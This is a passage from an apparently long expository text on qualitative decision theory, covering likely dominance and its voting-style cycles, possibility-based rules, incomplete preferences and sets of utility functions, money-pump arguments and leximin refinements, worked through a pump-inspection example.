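The condition is also stronger than a lack of numbers can justify. Suppose there are two states, and $f$ costs 0 in the first and 30 in the second. Compare it with one act that costs 6 in both states, and with another that costs 40 in the first and 6 in the second. In each comparison, $f$ is better in the first state and worse in the second, so ordinal invariance requires the same answer. But someone who knows only the order of the costs can see that the worst result of $f$ is worse than that of the first rival and better than that of the second. Maximin uses this information, which ordinal invariance excludes.

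### A cycle among three acts

The likely dominance rule compares two acts at a time, and the results may be inconsistent with one another. Fargier and Perny give an example with three equally probable states and three outcomes. Here the outcomes are payments.

| Act | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $f$ | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| $g$ | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| $h$ | 10 | 30 | 20 |

Act $f$ yields more than $g$ in states 1 and 2, so it beats $g$ with probability 2/3. Act $g$ yields more than $h$ in states 1 and 3, and $h$ yields more than $f$ in states 2 and 3. So $f$ beats $g$, $g$ beats $h$, and $h$ beats $f$.

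All three acts give each payment with probability 1/3. They are the same lottery, so expected utility ranks them equally whatever the utilities are. The rule gives a strict preference between each pair, even though there seems to be no reason to prefer one act to another.

These preferences also leave you open to a money pump. If you own $f$, you would pay a dealer one cent to exchange it for $h$, another to exchange $h$ for $g$ and a third to get $f$ back, because a cent doesn't change which act pays more in any state.

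The acts in a cycle need not be equally good by other standards. Dubois and colleagues use an example with six states in their 1997 paper:

| State | Probability | Payment from $f$ | Payment from $g$ | Payment from $h$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2/9 | 5 | 0 | −25 |
| 2 | 1/9 | 100 | −15 | 0 |
| 3 | 1/9 | 0 | 100 | −40 |
| 4 | 2/9 | 0 | −10 | 20 |
| 5 | 1/9 | −10 | 0 | 40 |
| 6 | 2/9 | −10 | 10 | 0 |

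Again $f$ beats $g$, $g$ beats $h$ and $h$ beats $f$, each with probability 5/9. Their expected payments are about 8.9, 9.4 and −1.1 respectively, so the rule ranks $h$ above $f$ even though $h$ loses money on average and $f$ makes money. Changing the payments doesn't change the rule's rankings as long as the order of the payments within each state stays the same.

### States as voters

These cycles are well known in voting theory. If the acts are candidates and the states are voters, each state votes for the act that does better in it, and its vote is weighted by its probability. Likely dominance is then majority rule. In the eighteenth century, Condorcet showed that majority preferences can form a cycle even if every voter has a consistent ranking, and the first table above is his standard example.

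In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the trouble extends beyond majority rule. Suppose a method turns any set of individual rankings of three or more candidates into a complete and transitive group ranking. Suppose too that it respects unanimous preferences and ranks any two candidates based only on how each voter ranks those two. Then one voter is a dictator, whose strict preferences the group always follows.

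Ordinal invariance corresponds to the last of these conditions, together with a requirement to treat all candidates alike. It lets the preference between two acts depend only on which is better in each state. Savage's framework includes every assignment of outcomes to states, so every combination of "votes" occurs among the acts.

A dictator is less objectionable here than in politics because states, unlike voters, have no right to equal treatment, and a more likely state should count for more. But it is still objectionable that one state could decide a choice no matter how much is at stake in the others.

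### What transitivity requires

The three-act example shows what condition likelihood must satisfy to rule out cycles. Replace the three states with events A, B and C, of which exactly one must happen. Suppose that "A or B" is likelier than C, and that "A or C" is likelier than B. Then $f$ beats $g$ and $g$ beats $h$. If strict preference is transitive, $f$ must also beat $h$. But $f$ does better than $h$ only in A, so A must be likelier than "B or C".

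Probabilities don't generally meet this requirement. If A, B and C have probabilities 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25, then "A or B" is likelier than C and "A or C" is likelier than B, but A is less likely than "B or C". The requirement does hold in Fargier and Perny's other example, where the probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, $f$ beats both $g$ and $h$, and $g$ beats $h$. These probabilities are big-stepped, meaning that each is greater than the sum of the smaller ones.

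If we count people as believing whatever they think more likely than its negation, the requirement also implies that someone who believes "not C" and "not B" must believe "neither B nor C". This principle, that beliefs combine, holds for ranks of disbelief but not for probability thresholds. It is also basic to nonmonotonic reasoning, in which people draw conclusions from what is normally true and withdraw them when they learn of an exception. Dubois, Fargier, Perny and colleagues therefore regard their results as giving such reasoning a foundation in the theory of choice.

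Possibility orderings meet the requirement because an event is as plausible as its most plausible state. To get a transitive rule from them, Dubois and colleagues compare events by necessity, which grades an event by how implausible its negation is. Under this rule, $f$ beats $g$ when the most plausible state in which $f$ does better is more plausible than any state in which $g$ does better.

They prove transitivity by dividing the states into 13 groups, but there is a shorter argument. Suppose that $f$ beats $g$ and $g$ beats $h$, and let $L$ be the highest level of plausibility at which either pair has different outcomes. At $L$ and above, $f$ is never worse than $g$, and $g$ is never worse than $h$, so no state there favors $h$ over $f$. In at least one state at $L$, one of the two comparisons is strict, so $f$ is better than $h$ in that state. Therefore $f$ beats $h$.

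Fargier and Perny show that requiring strict preference to be transitive greatly restricts how acts can be ranked. If ordinal invariance and Savage's third postulate also hold, and there are at least three outcomes of different value, then exactly one group of states is "predominant". If $f$ is better than $g$ in every state of that group, $f$ is preferred to $g$ regardless of their outcomes in other states. If one state in the group favors $f$ and another favors $g$, neither act is preferred to the other. Voting theorists call this arrangement an oligarchy because the members can decide together and each can block a decision. If two acts tie throughout the group, a second group drawn from the remaining states may decide, and so on.

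The necessity version fits this pattern, with one group for each level of plausibility. Dubois, Fargier and Perny prove that if unanimity and anonymity conditions are added, only a necessity measure can represent likelihood. Using possibility instead of necessity in the original definition gives a much weaker rule, under which an act beats its rival only if it is strictly better in *every* one of the most plausible states. The other states never break a tie. The free warranty against cracks would again have no effect.

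Even in the necessity version, indifference is not transitive, although strict preference is. Suppose three states are equally plausible and a ticket either wins a prize or doesn't. A ticket that wins only in state 3 ties with one that wins only in state 1 and with one that wins in states 1 and 2, because in both pairs each ticket wins where the other loses. Yet the ticket for states 1 and 2 is strictly preferred to the ticket for state 1 alone.

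If we also require indifference to be transitive, each group shrinks to a single state. The most plausible state then decides every choice in which it makes a difference, the second most plausible decides when the first doesn't, and so on. This rule orders states lexicographically, whereas the earlier examples with infinite values ordered kinds of outcome. Someone who follows it can't regard two possible states as equally plausible, so it can't describe a person who has no idea what will happen.

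### Indecisive or overconfident

The next table applies the transitive version of the rule to the choice between running on and the cheap inspection. Only the ordering of the states changes from row to row. Running on still costs 0, 30 or 1,500, and the inspection still costs 6.

| What the operator thinks | Deciding states | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "Sound" is the most plausible state | Sound | Run on |
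| "Sound" and "worn" are equally plausible, "cracked" less so | Sound and worn | No preference |
| All three states are equally plausible | All three | No preference |
| "Sound" is ruled out and "worn" is likelier than "cracked" | Worn | Inspect |

In the first row, the rule makes the operator overconfident, acting as if the pump were sure to be sound. The rule ignores much more than small probabilities. With probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, someone following it would accept an act that gains 1 in the first state and loses 1,000 in each of the others, for an average loss of 399.4.

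The rule cannot decide between the acts in the third row, where every state is equally plausible. In that case, one act beats another only if it is at least as good in all states and better in some. Running on would have an expected cost of 510 if each of the three states had a probability of 1/3, but it saves 6 when the pump is sound, which is enough to block a preference for inspecting.

The indecision is more extreme in a lottery with a thousand tickets that are equally likely to win, a prize of 500 and a ticket price of 499. Buying a ticket gains 1 if it wins and loses 499 if it doesn't. The thousand results are equally plausible and buying is better in one of them, so the rule does not favor refusing.

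Small changes of opinion can also have large effects. An operator who thinks "sound" only slightly more plausible than "worn" runs the pump and won't pay even a dollar for an inspection. If the two become equally plausible, the operator has no preference, even if wear would cost a million. Only the last row gives a clearly good result, where the most plausible state happens to be one in which an inspection is worthwhile.

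### Three sizes of difference

Both faults come partly from the limited information about value that the rule can use. Bouyssou and Pirlot analyze this by comparing differences between outcomes. They count getting $x$ instead of $y$ as at least as large a difference as getting $z$ instead of $w$ if, whenever one act is at least as good as another and the two yield $z$ and $w$ respectively in some state, the first would still be at least as good if they yielded $x$ and $y$ there instead.

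Suppose the cheap inspection cost 9.5 if the pump turned out to be sound and 6 otherwise. Its expected cost would be about 9.3, so running on, at 9.0, would become the better choice. Under expected utility, the choice can therefore depend on whether running on saves 9.5 or 6 in the sound state, but under likely dominance it never does.

Bouyssou and Pirlot prove that a rule of this kind distinguishes at most three sizes of difference: positive, zero and negative. The five costs in the pump example (0, 6, 9.5, 30 and 1,500) differ from one another by ten amounts. Each amount can be a gain or a loss, so with zero included, expected cost distinguishes 21 sizes of difference.

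Their main theorem makes this the defining feature of the rule. It uses four conditions on preferences between acts. Two of them, which expected utility also satisfies, ensure that any two differences are comparable and that a loss is the mirror image of the corresponding gain. The other two allow differences to have only three sizes. A preference that counts every act as at least as good as itself follows likely dominance exactly when it meets all four conditions. The proof doesn't assume transitivity, so trying to avoid cycles isn't the reason the rule uses so little information about value. Majority voting among states already has this limitation, and a transitive version adds a second restriction, on likelihood.

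### Boutilier's most normal states

Boutilier also kept likelihood and value on separate scales, but his logic doesn't compare acts state by state. *Defeasible Preferences and Goal Derivation* (Boutilier, 1994), a longer account of that logic, ranks possible states separately by how normal and how desirable they are. He treats the two scales as incomparable because users' statements about normality and preference give only the order within each scale, not the scales' relative sizes.

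The basic statement, "ideally B, given A", is true when B holds in all the most desirable states in which A holds. Such statements allow exceptions. A user can ideally want coffee, but want tea if the coffee urn is empty, and want coffee again if the urn is empty and it is late at night. These preferences don't contradict each other, because each concerns the best states in a different set.

What is ideal also depends on which facts one takes as given. "If it rains, ideally you have an umbrella" and "it is raining" don't together imply "ideally you have an umbrella", since it may not rain in the best states overall. A program therefore has to work out what is ideal given everything it knows or can reasonably assume. When a rule says "if A, ideally B" and the program can change A, doing so may be better than bringing about B, so Boutilier adds a simple model of what the program can control.

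He does without numbers because measuring a user's utilities takes at least as many questions as there are possible states, and 20 true-or-false facts give more than a million states. His system instead lets the user mention a few preferences and assumes there are no others.

One way to decide is to choose the act that is best in the most normal states that fit the evidence. If "sound" is the most normal state of the pump, the operator should run it. After the rattle, "worn" becomes the most normal of the remaining states, so the operator should buy the cheap inspection. So far, this advice matches the table.

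The two approaches differ when several states are equally normal. If "sound" and "worn" are both among the most normal states, likely dominance does not settle the choice. Boutilier's logic allows either maximin or maximax. Maximin selects the inspection, because paying 6 is better than the 30 that running on might cost, and maximax selects running on. Both rules are more decisive than likely dominance because they compare outcomes across states, which ordinal invariance forbids.

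A rule that considers only the most normal states is decisive, but it ignores all other states, even when they could break a tie. An operator who regards only "sound" as fully normal therefore sees no value in a free warranty against cracks. Dubois and Fargier call rules that focus on the most plausible states "too adventurous".

### Keeping the orderings and dropping ordinal invariance

Fargier and Perny looked for other ways to avoid the problem. Letting the value of an outcome depend on the state doesn't help, because each state still ranks the acts and the voting problem is unchanged. Requiring transitivity only among the available acts doesn't help either if those acts include every way of assigning three different outcomes to three states that matter. The weaker requirement that strict preferences never form a cycle would guarantee a best act in any finite set, but it still gives some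 state an absolute veto.

They find it more promising to drop ordinal invariance and let the comparison of two acts depend on a third option. One method sets a target and ranks acts by how likely they are to reach it. Each act's rank then depends only on the likelihood of one event, reaching the target, so if the ordering of events is transitive, the ordering of acts is too. The three acts in the cycle rank equally because all three are equally likely to reach any given payment.

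The best choice for the pump depends on the target. If the aim is to pay no more than 10, both inspections are certain to succeed and running on isn't, so the operator should inspect but has no reason to choose the cheaper inspection. If the aim is to pay no more than 6, the cheap inspection ranks first, running on second and the expensive inspection last. If the aim is to pay nothing, running on ranks first and the inspections tie.

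A more cautious method uses every possible target at once. One act is at least as good as another if, for every outcome, it is at least as likely to yield that outcome or something better. This is a qualitative version of stochastic dominance. With numerical probabilities, the method ranks one act at least as high as another exactly when the first has at least as much expected utility under *every* utility function that keeps the outcomes in the same order.

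It correctly ranks the cheap inspection above the expensive one. But running on is more likely than either inspection to cost nothing, and less likely to cost at most 9.5. Neither running on nor inspecting is therefore at least as good as the other, so the two orderings do not settle the operator's main question.

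## Must every two options be comparable?

Stochastic dominance didn't rank the pump operator's two options, running on and inspecting, but that doesn't imply that they are equally good. Two options are equally good if each is at least as good as the other, and incomparable if neither is. In both cases you prefer neither option, so you need a further question to tell which case you are in.

### The small-improvement test

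Suppose an engineer has job offers from a hospital and a shipyard and prefers neither. The shipyard then adds 100 dollars to its yearly salary. If the jobs had been equally good, the shipyard job would now be better, because anything better than one of two equally good options is also better than the other. So if the engineer would welcome the 100 dollars but still prefers neither job, the jobs were not equally good.

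Hare (2010) sets out the full pattern in *Take the sugar*. You have no preference between A and B. You prefer A+ to A and B+ to B, where the plus sign marks a mild sweetener, yet you have no preference between A+ and B, or between A and B+. Gustafsson argues in *Money-Pump Arguments* that the distinction between a gap and a tie requires some such difference in behaviour. If the smallest sweetener always decided the choice, people with gaps in their preferences would choose exactly as people with ties do.

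The test relies on transitivity. Suppose you like sweet coffee and can tell one lump of sugar from three, but not one from two or two from three. You are indifferent between a cup with one lump and a cup with two. Adding two lumps to the first cup improves it, but it is still no better than the second. You can compare all these cups, but your indifference isn't transitive. In *Small amendment arguments*, van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025) derive the exact conditions under which this test and two variants reveal incompleteness. They conclude that such results need not make rational choice impossible, and that the results arguably do so only if the person's preferences are complete. In that case, as with the coffee, the results point to a failure of transitivity.

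### Ties between ranks

Ranks also produce ties that remain after small improvements. In the order-of-magnitude calculation, both inspections have order 0, and they still tie if the price of the expensive one drops from 9.5 to 9.4. The operator clearly prefers paying 6 to paying 9.4, but rounding removes both that difference and the price cut. If the calculation ranked the inspection at 9.4 above the same inspection at 9.5, transitivity would also put it above everything that tied with the inspection at 9.5.

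Other ties are harder to interpret. In Giang and Shenoy's theory, running on and the expensive inspection were both worth (0, 2). An operator with this tie might think the two exactly equal, might slightly prefer running on because its expected cost is 9.0 rather than 9.5, or might be unable to decide between them. Indecision has to appear as a tie because the theory's completeness axiom leaves no other way to record it. To find out which reading is right, one has to ask the operator whether a small discount on the inspection would settle the choice.

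### More than one utility function

Expected utility theory can represent indecision directly. Von Neumann and Morgenstern remarked in 1944 that, without completeness, utility would have many dimensions instead of one, but they did not work this out. Aumann's *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962) uses a single utility function. If one lottery is better than another, it has the higher expected utility, and if two are equally good, their expected utilities are equal. But a higher expected utility doesn't show that a lottery is better, because the two may be incomparable.

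Suppose that a cracked pump might also injure someone. The operator cannot decide whether to count a crack as a bill of 1,500 or to double that figure to allow for the injury. Each view gives a utility function, and the table shows the expected costs.

| Act | Crack counted as 1,500 | Crack counted as 3,000 | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run on | 9.0 | 16.5 | 12.75 |
| Dear inspection | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
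| Cheap inspection | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The cheap inspection is best on both views, so the operator can buy it without settling how bad an injury is. If it is unavailable, running on is better on the first view and worse on the second, so the two remaining acts are incomparable. They pass the small-improvement test, because cutting the price of the inspection from 9.5 to 9.4 does not change the ranking on either view. But the inspection is better than running on at a price of 9.0 or less, and worse at 16.5 or more.

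The average in the last column is a utility function of Aumann's kind. It respects every preference on which the two views agree, but it also ranks the expensive inspection above running on, a ranking the operator never made. With a weight of 0.99 on the first view, the expected cost of running on is about 9.1 and that ranking reverses. Manolo (2002), in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, a pseudonymous draft of a paper published two years later, explains that nobody can work out the person's preferences from such a function. Maximizing it finds one option that no other option beats, whereas the full set of utility functions finds all of them.

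Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, the published version, prove that such a set is always available under mild conditions. Preferences that are transitive, independent and continuous, and that count every lottery as at least as good as itself, have a set $U$ of utility functions for which

$$p \text{ is at least as good as } q\iff E_p(u)\ge E_q(u)\ \text{ for every } u \text{ in } U.$$

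Here $E_p(u)$ is the expected value of $u$ under lottery $p$. Any preferences that come from such a set also meet the conditions.

When there are finitely many prizes, the proof has a simple geometric core:

1. Write each lottery as a list of probabilities, one for each prize. Subtracting the list for $q$ from the list for $p$ gives the changes in probability involved in moving from $q$ to $p$.
2. By independence, whether $p$ is at least as good as $q$ depends only on the proportions of these changes. Together with transitivity, it also means that adding two acceptable changes gives another acceptable change. The acceptable changes therefore form a cone.
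3. Continuity ensures that the cone includes its boundary. Any such cone is the region where a number of half-spaces overlap.
4. Each half-space contains the changes that do not lower the expected value of one particular utility function. A change is acceptable when it lies in all of them.

Completeness would require that, for every change, either the change or its reverse be acceptable. Unless the person is indifferent among all lotteries, the cone must then be a single half-space, which leaves one utility function, as in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem.

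The set $U$ is unique, except that one can add positive multiples of its members, constants, weighted sums and limits of these without changing any preference. For example, adding the average in the last column to the operator's two utility functions would change no preference, because an act that is better under both functions is also better on average.

The continuity condition has to be slightly stronger here than in the usual theory. If each lottery in one sequence is at least as good as its partner in another, the limit of the first sequence must be at least as good as the limit of the second. Aumann (1964), in a correction to his original paper, had already found that some of his results needed either a stronger continuity condition or preferences defined by finitely many functions. *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* examines a more abstract setting,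 where a standard continuity condition is enough if the space has countably many dimensions but may not be if it has uncountably many.

The size of the set of utility functions determines how often the operator is undecided. If the set contains only one function, every two options are comparable. If it contains every function that prefers lower costs, the rule becomes stochastic dominance, which leaves many pairs incomparable. The operator with two views falls between these extremes.

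### Gaps in belief

Indecision can also come from imprecise beliefs. If the operator can say only that the probability of a crack is between 0.004 and 0.006, the expected cost of running on is between 7.5 and 10.5, so running on is again incomparable with the expensive inspection, which costs 9.5. Nau, in *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*, shows that dropping completeness from a standard set of axioms for subjective probability gives a set of expected utilities in which the value of an outcome may depend on the state. Nau has to strengthen another axiom to get a set containing only ordinary pairs of one probability function and one utility function.

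Lehmann (1996), in *Generalized Qualitative Probability*, explores incomparable acts, a study Savage had expected to be a blind alley. He starts with three coins. You believe that coin 1 is fair, and you know little about coins 2 and 3 except that coin 2 lands heads more often than coin 3. You may then be undecided between betting on heads with coin 1 and with coin 2, and also between coin 1 and coin 3, even though you definitely prefer coin 2 to coin 3.

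Lehmann keeps transitivity, drops completeness and makes each preference relative to an event. One may prefer $g$ to $f$ given A, prefer $f$ to $g$ given A, be indifferent, or be undecided. His main postulates are these, where A and B are events that cannot both happen:

- A preference given A depends only on the outcomes in A.
- If $g$ is at least as good as $f$ given A, and they are equally good given B, then $g$ is at least as good given "A or B".
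- If $g$ is at least as good as $f$ given "A or B", and they are equally good given B, then $g$ is at least as good given A, unless A is negligible compared with B.
- Preferences between guaranteed outcomes do not depend on which event has happened.

An event A is negligible compared with B if a person's preferences given "A or B" are the same as those given B alone. These postulates let Lehmann derive the sure-thing principle, which Savage had to assume. Strict dominance, however, can fail. If the operator treats cracks as negligible compared with the other states, a free warranty against cracks has no value, even though cracks are possible.

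Lehmann also rejects Savage's condition that a person's choice of which event to bet on should not depend on the prize. If you know the exact chance of winning one lottery but have only a vague idea of the chance of winning another, you could reasonably choose the second when the prize is small and the first when it is large. Lehmann therefore counts event B as at least as plausible as event A only if betting on B is at least as good as betting on A whatever the prizes are.

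The resulting orderings of events include those given by ordinary probabilities and those in which the most plausible state alone determines the ranking. Lehmann proves that his postulates imply all the properties he lists for such orderings, and that any ordering with those properties comes from some preferences that satisfy the postulates. But he leaves the theory of utility for later work, so the operator learns what form beliefs can take but still has no formula for valuing acts.

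### A gain and a loss of the same order

Order-of-magnitude calculations can leave two options incomparable even when the operator can rank every probability and every outcome. Suppose an overhaul of the pump could save 2,000 or cost 3,000, and both results are serious possibilities. If the probability of a saving is 0.7, the expected gain is 0.7 × 2,000 − 0.3 × 3,000 = 500. At even odds, there is an expected loss of 500. Both probabilities have rank 0 in either case, so the ranks cannot determine whether the overhaul has an expected gain or an expected loss.

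Wilson's calculus has a special value for such sums. It writes $(+,n)$ for a positive quantity of order $\varepsilon^n$ and $(-,n)$ for a negative one. The third symbol, $(0,n)$, stands for a quantity of unknown sign that is of order $\varepsilon^n$ or smaller. A gain and a loss then add up as follows:

$$(+,m)+(-,n)=\begin{cases}(+,m)&\text{if } m<n,\\(-,n)&\text{if } m>n,\\(0,m)&\text{if } m=n.\end{cases}$$

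Since ε is small, a lower exponent means a larger amount. With ε = 0.1, the overhaul's possible gain is $(+,-3)$ and its possible loss is $(-,-3)$, so its expected value is $(0,-3)$. This case is "ambiguous" under Pearl's rule.

One value is greater than another if subtracting the second from the first gives a plus sign. The overhaul is therefore unranked against doing nothing, and a rebate of 50 doesn't change this, because $(0,-3)+(+,-1)$ is still $(0,-3)$. Even a rebate of 5,000 leaves it unranked, although the operator would then be certain to gain at least 2,000. An operator who has the actual figures can avoid this by adding the rebate to each outcome before rounding. Both outcomes are then positive, so the expected value is too.

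The overhaul passes the small-improvement test, as the engineer's two jobs do, but for a different reason. Better estimates of the saving, the cost and their probabilities would settle whether to overhaul the pump, but they would not establish how much a career in a hospital is worth.

Like the theory of Dubra and colleagues, Wilson's calculus ranks two options only when many assignments of numbers give the same order. But Dubra and colleagues apply the same utility function to both options in each comparison, so every function that gives lower costs higher utility ranks the cheap inspection above the expensive one. Wilson's calculus lets the numbers vary separately for each option, so it leaves the two inspections unranked.

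Adding the same amount to both sides of a comparison can also erase a preference. A certain gain of order 0 is better than nothing. If we add a loss of order 0 to both, they become $(0,0)$ and $(-,0)$, which Wilson's calculus does not rank because the first quantity might be −2 and the second −1.

Marinescu and Wilson (2012), in *Order-of-Magnitude Influence Diagrams*, avoid this with a slightly stronger ordering. They count a quantity of unknown sign as at least as good as a certain loss of the same or a larger order. Adding the same amount to both sides then preserves every "at least as good" judgement. However, some of these judgements can be false of the underlying numbers, as when the quantity of unknown sign is actually −2 and the certain loss is −1.

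When no option is best, their method returns the undominated options, those that no other option beats. If the operator can choose among the overhaul, a guaranteed gain of 5 and a guaranteed loss of 5, the method discards the loss and keeps the other two. Marinescu and Wilson prove that if one may also mix options, one never needs to keep more than two values, however many options there are. Suppose three gambles have unknown signs and sizes of order 1,000, 100 and 10, so that none beats another. A mixture that yields the first with a probability of rank 1, and the third otherwise, has the same order as the second, so the second can be dropped. This limit of two values keeps the sets small enough to use in problems with several successive decisions.

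### Can a dealer exploit indecision?

Some economists, including Aumann, have denied that rationality requires completeness. Gustafsson defends the requirement with a money-pump argument. Suppose you have an apple and no preference between an apple and an orange, even if one of them costs you a cent or two.

In a simple version of the pump, a dealer offers you an orange for your apple, then offers the apple back for the orange plus one cent. You have no preference against either trade. If you accept both, you have paid a cent for an apple you already owned. But you could equally well keep the orange, so the dealer can't count on making a profit. Gustafsson also argues that you should decline the first trade as a precaution, because it could leave you worse off and could not get you anything you prefer to the apple.

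A second pump turns this precaution against you. The dealer makes up to four offers, and accepting any of them ends the series:

1. Keep the apple and pay one cent.
2. Keep the apple and pay two cents.
3. Exchange the apple for the orange.
4. Exchange the apple for the orange and pay one cent.

You could keep the apple for nothing by refusing all four offers, but Gustafsson thinks you would not. The argument works backward from the last offer, which you might accept because you have no preference there. Refusing the third offer could therefore leave you with the orange less a cent, which is worse than the orange, and could not get you anything you prefer to the orange. As a precaution, you would accept the third offer. The second offer then amounts to a choice between the apple less two cents and the orange, and you might choose either. Refusing the first offer could therefore leave you with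 the apple less two cents, and could not get you anything you prefer to the apple less one cent. So you accept the first offer and pay the cent. With many such series, the dealer could take a large sum from you.

Gustafsson lists ten assumptions behind this argument. One of them, decision-tree separability, is that what it is rational to choose at any point depends only on the options still open, not on what you turned down earlier. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, a forum post, objects to this assumption. Suppose you remember the options you have turned down and never accept anything worse than one of them. You would refuse the second offer, because it is worse than the first, and the fourth, because it is worse than the third. You can then refuse the first offer knowing that you will end up with either the apple or the orange at no cost.

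Gustafsson replies that an option you can no longer have is a sunk cost, and that only your preferences among the remaining options should guide you. But the rule only chooses between options that you do not rank, so it never makes you take something you like less, whereas sticking to a plan did in Kosonen's pump against small-probability thresholds. The reply is therefore not strong here, and this pump is a much weaker argument for completeness than Kosonen's is against thresholds.

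A person with such a rule still differs from someone with complete preferences, although the difference may not show within one series of offers, where earlier choices guide later ones as preferences would. In a new series tomorrow, the same person could choose the orange, and might still choose it if the apple were one cent cheaper, whereas someone who thought the two fruits exactly equal would always take the discount.

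*There are no coherence theorems* argues more generally that the conclusions of money-pump arguments aren't theorems, because they depend on substantive assumptions about rational choice. It says the money pump for completeness relies on a crucial assumption that is probably false. It also distinguishes the claim that reason requires complete preferences from the claim, common in AI safety discussions, that sufficiently advanced artificial agents will have them.

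Gustafsson has a better answer to the complaint that nobody has an opinion about every pair of options. He takes a preference to be a disposition to rank two options if one were to compare them. Similarly, a calculator can work out the sum of any two numbers without having stored it. This answers the complaint for pairs that a person has never considered, but it doesn't help the engineer who has spent a month comparing the hospital with the shipyard and still cannot rank them.

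### Take the sugar

Incomplete preferences also raise a puzzle about choices under uncertainty. In Hare's case, you have no preference between two items, A and B. Someone tosses a fair coin to decide which item goes into which of two closed boxes, then adds a dollar to one box. Should you take the box with the dollar?

The table uses two utility functions. The first assigns 10 to A and 4 to B, the second assigns 4 to A and 10 to B, and both assign 1 to the dollar.

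| Coin | Box with the dollar | Other box | First function | Second function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | A and a dollar | B | 11 against 4 | 5 against 10 |
| Tails | B and a dollar | A | 5 against 10 | 11 against 4 |
| Expected value | | | 8 against 7 | 8 against 7 |

The box with the dollar has the higher expected utility under both functions, so it is the better choice under Dubra and colleagues' rule. This holds for any set of utility functions if the extra dollar adds utility under each of them, because both boxes offer an even chance of A or B and only one adds a dollar.

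But you would have no preference for that box if you knew how the coin had landed. After heads, you would be choosing between A plus a dollar and B, and after tails, between B plus a dollar and A. In both cases, the functions differ on which option is better. So you already know that looking inside the boxes would remove your preference, which may seem to show that you have no good reason for it now.

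This argument sounds like that of Savage's businessman, but he would have bought the property whichever party won, whereas you have no preference in either case. Lehmann's postulates combine preferences and indifference across separate events, but they do not require someone who is undecided in each event to be undecided overall. By contrast, a rule that only compares how the acts do in each state gives no reason to take the dollar. Refusing free money when the chances of getting each item are the same seems the stranger result, so it is better to take the dollar, as Hare's title advises.

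### Precision and completeness are separate choices

A theory can use exact numbers and still leave options unranked, and it can use very coarse grades and still rank everything.

| Material | Ranks every pair | Leaves some pairs unranked |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical probabilities and utilities | Von Neumann and Morgenstern | Dubra and colleagues |
| Ranks or ordinal grades | Giang and Shenoy; the pessimistic rule | Wilson; qualitative stochastic dominance |

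Infinite values fit the same pattern. If a person's preferences are complete, Herzberg's lexicographic utilities represent them exactly. If they are incomplete, he uses Aumann's result to prove a version that holds in only one direction. Lehmann likewise describes his two departures from Savage, incomparable acts and negligible events, as essentially independent, so one can adopt either without the other.

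An operator whose utility functions all assign higher utility to lower costs keeps independence and strict dominance, but it sometimes gives no answer. The pessimistic rule always gives an answer, but it assigns no value to a free warranty against cracks.

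## Can the lost distinctions be recovered?

The pessimistic rule ignores the free warranty because it ranks acts only by their most worrying states. Fargier and Sabbadin proposed breaking ties by comparing the acts' next most worrying states, and so on. With this change, qualitative rules can satisfy strict dominance and are special kinds of expected utility.

### Comparing whole lists

Suppose that three states are all fully possible and that three acts have these utilities:

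| Act | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | Worst to best | Best to worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 | 0.7, 0.4, 0.2 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2, 0.4, 0.9 | 0.9, 0.4, 0.2 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.2, 0.3, 0.9 | 0.9, 0.3, 0.2 |

Maximin ties all three acts because each has a worst utility of 0.2. *Leximin* sorts each act's utilities from worst to best and compares the lists entry by entry until they differ. The second entry is 0.3 for C and 0.4 for A and B, so C comes last. A and B differ only in the third entry, where B has 0.9 and A has 0.7, so B comes first.

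*Leximax* does the same with the lists sorted from best to worst. A comes last because its best utility is only 0.7. B and C tie at 0.9, and B then wins by 0.4 to 0.3. Maximax would leave B and C tied.

Both methods satisfy strict dominance. If an act gets better in one state and worse in none, no entry in its sorted list falls and at least one rises. They also satisfy the sure-thing principle. Leximin in effect counts how often each grade occurs under each act, finds the lowest grade where the counts differ, and prefers the act with the smaller count. A state in which both acts have the same outcome adds one to both acts' counts for that grade, so it can't affect the result.

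### The pump again

The pump's states are not equally possible, so the full rule has to sort twice, once within each state and once across states. For the pessimistic version, we give each state two grades: how possible it is, and how bad the act's outcome would be there, which is 1 minus its utility. The comparison then has three steps:

1. For each state, write the lower of the two grades first. This is how worrying the state is. If either grade is 0, the state is no worry at all.
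2. Order the act's states from most to least worrying, using the second grade to break ties.
3. Compare the two acts' most worrying states. The act with the less worrying one wins. If they are the same, compare the next pair.

The unrefined pessimistic value is 1 minus the first number in this list. The table uses the operator's earlier grades and adds the two free offers from earlier sections. The warranty cuts the bill for a crack from 1,500 to 50, which we can give a badness grade of 0.5. The contract caps the bill for wear at 9.5.

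| Act | Most worrying | Next | Least worrying | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap inspection | Sound: 0.1, 1 | Worn: 0.1, 0.5 | Cracked: 0.1, 0.15 | 6 |
| Run on with the contract | Worn: 0.2, 0.5 | Cracked: 0.15, 1 | Sound: 0, 1 | 8.0 |
| Dear inspection | Sound: 0.2, 1 | Worn: 0.2, 0.5 | Cracked: 0.15, 0.2 | 9.5 |
| Run on with the warranty | Worn: 0.4, 0.5 | Cracked: 0.15, 0.5 | Sound: 0, 1 | 1.75 |
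| Run on | Worn: 0.4, 0.5 | Cracked: 0.15, 1 | Sound: 0, 1 | 9.0 |

The acts appear in the refined rule's order. The warranty now has value, because the two versions of running on tie in the worn state but differ in the cracked one. Running on with the contract now ranks above the expensive inspection, whereas the original rule tied them at 0.8.

But running on with the warranty still comes fourth, although its expected cost is by far the lowest. The refinement can't change this, because by definition it keeps every strict preference of the original rule and only breaks ties, and the pessimistic rule already ranked both inspections strictly above running on.

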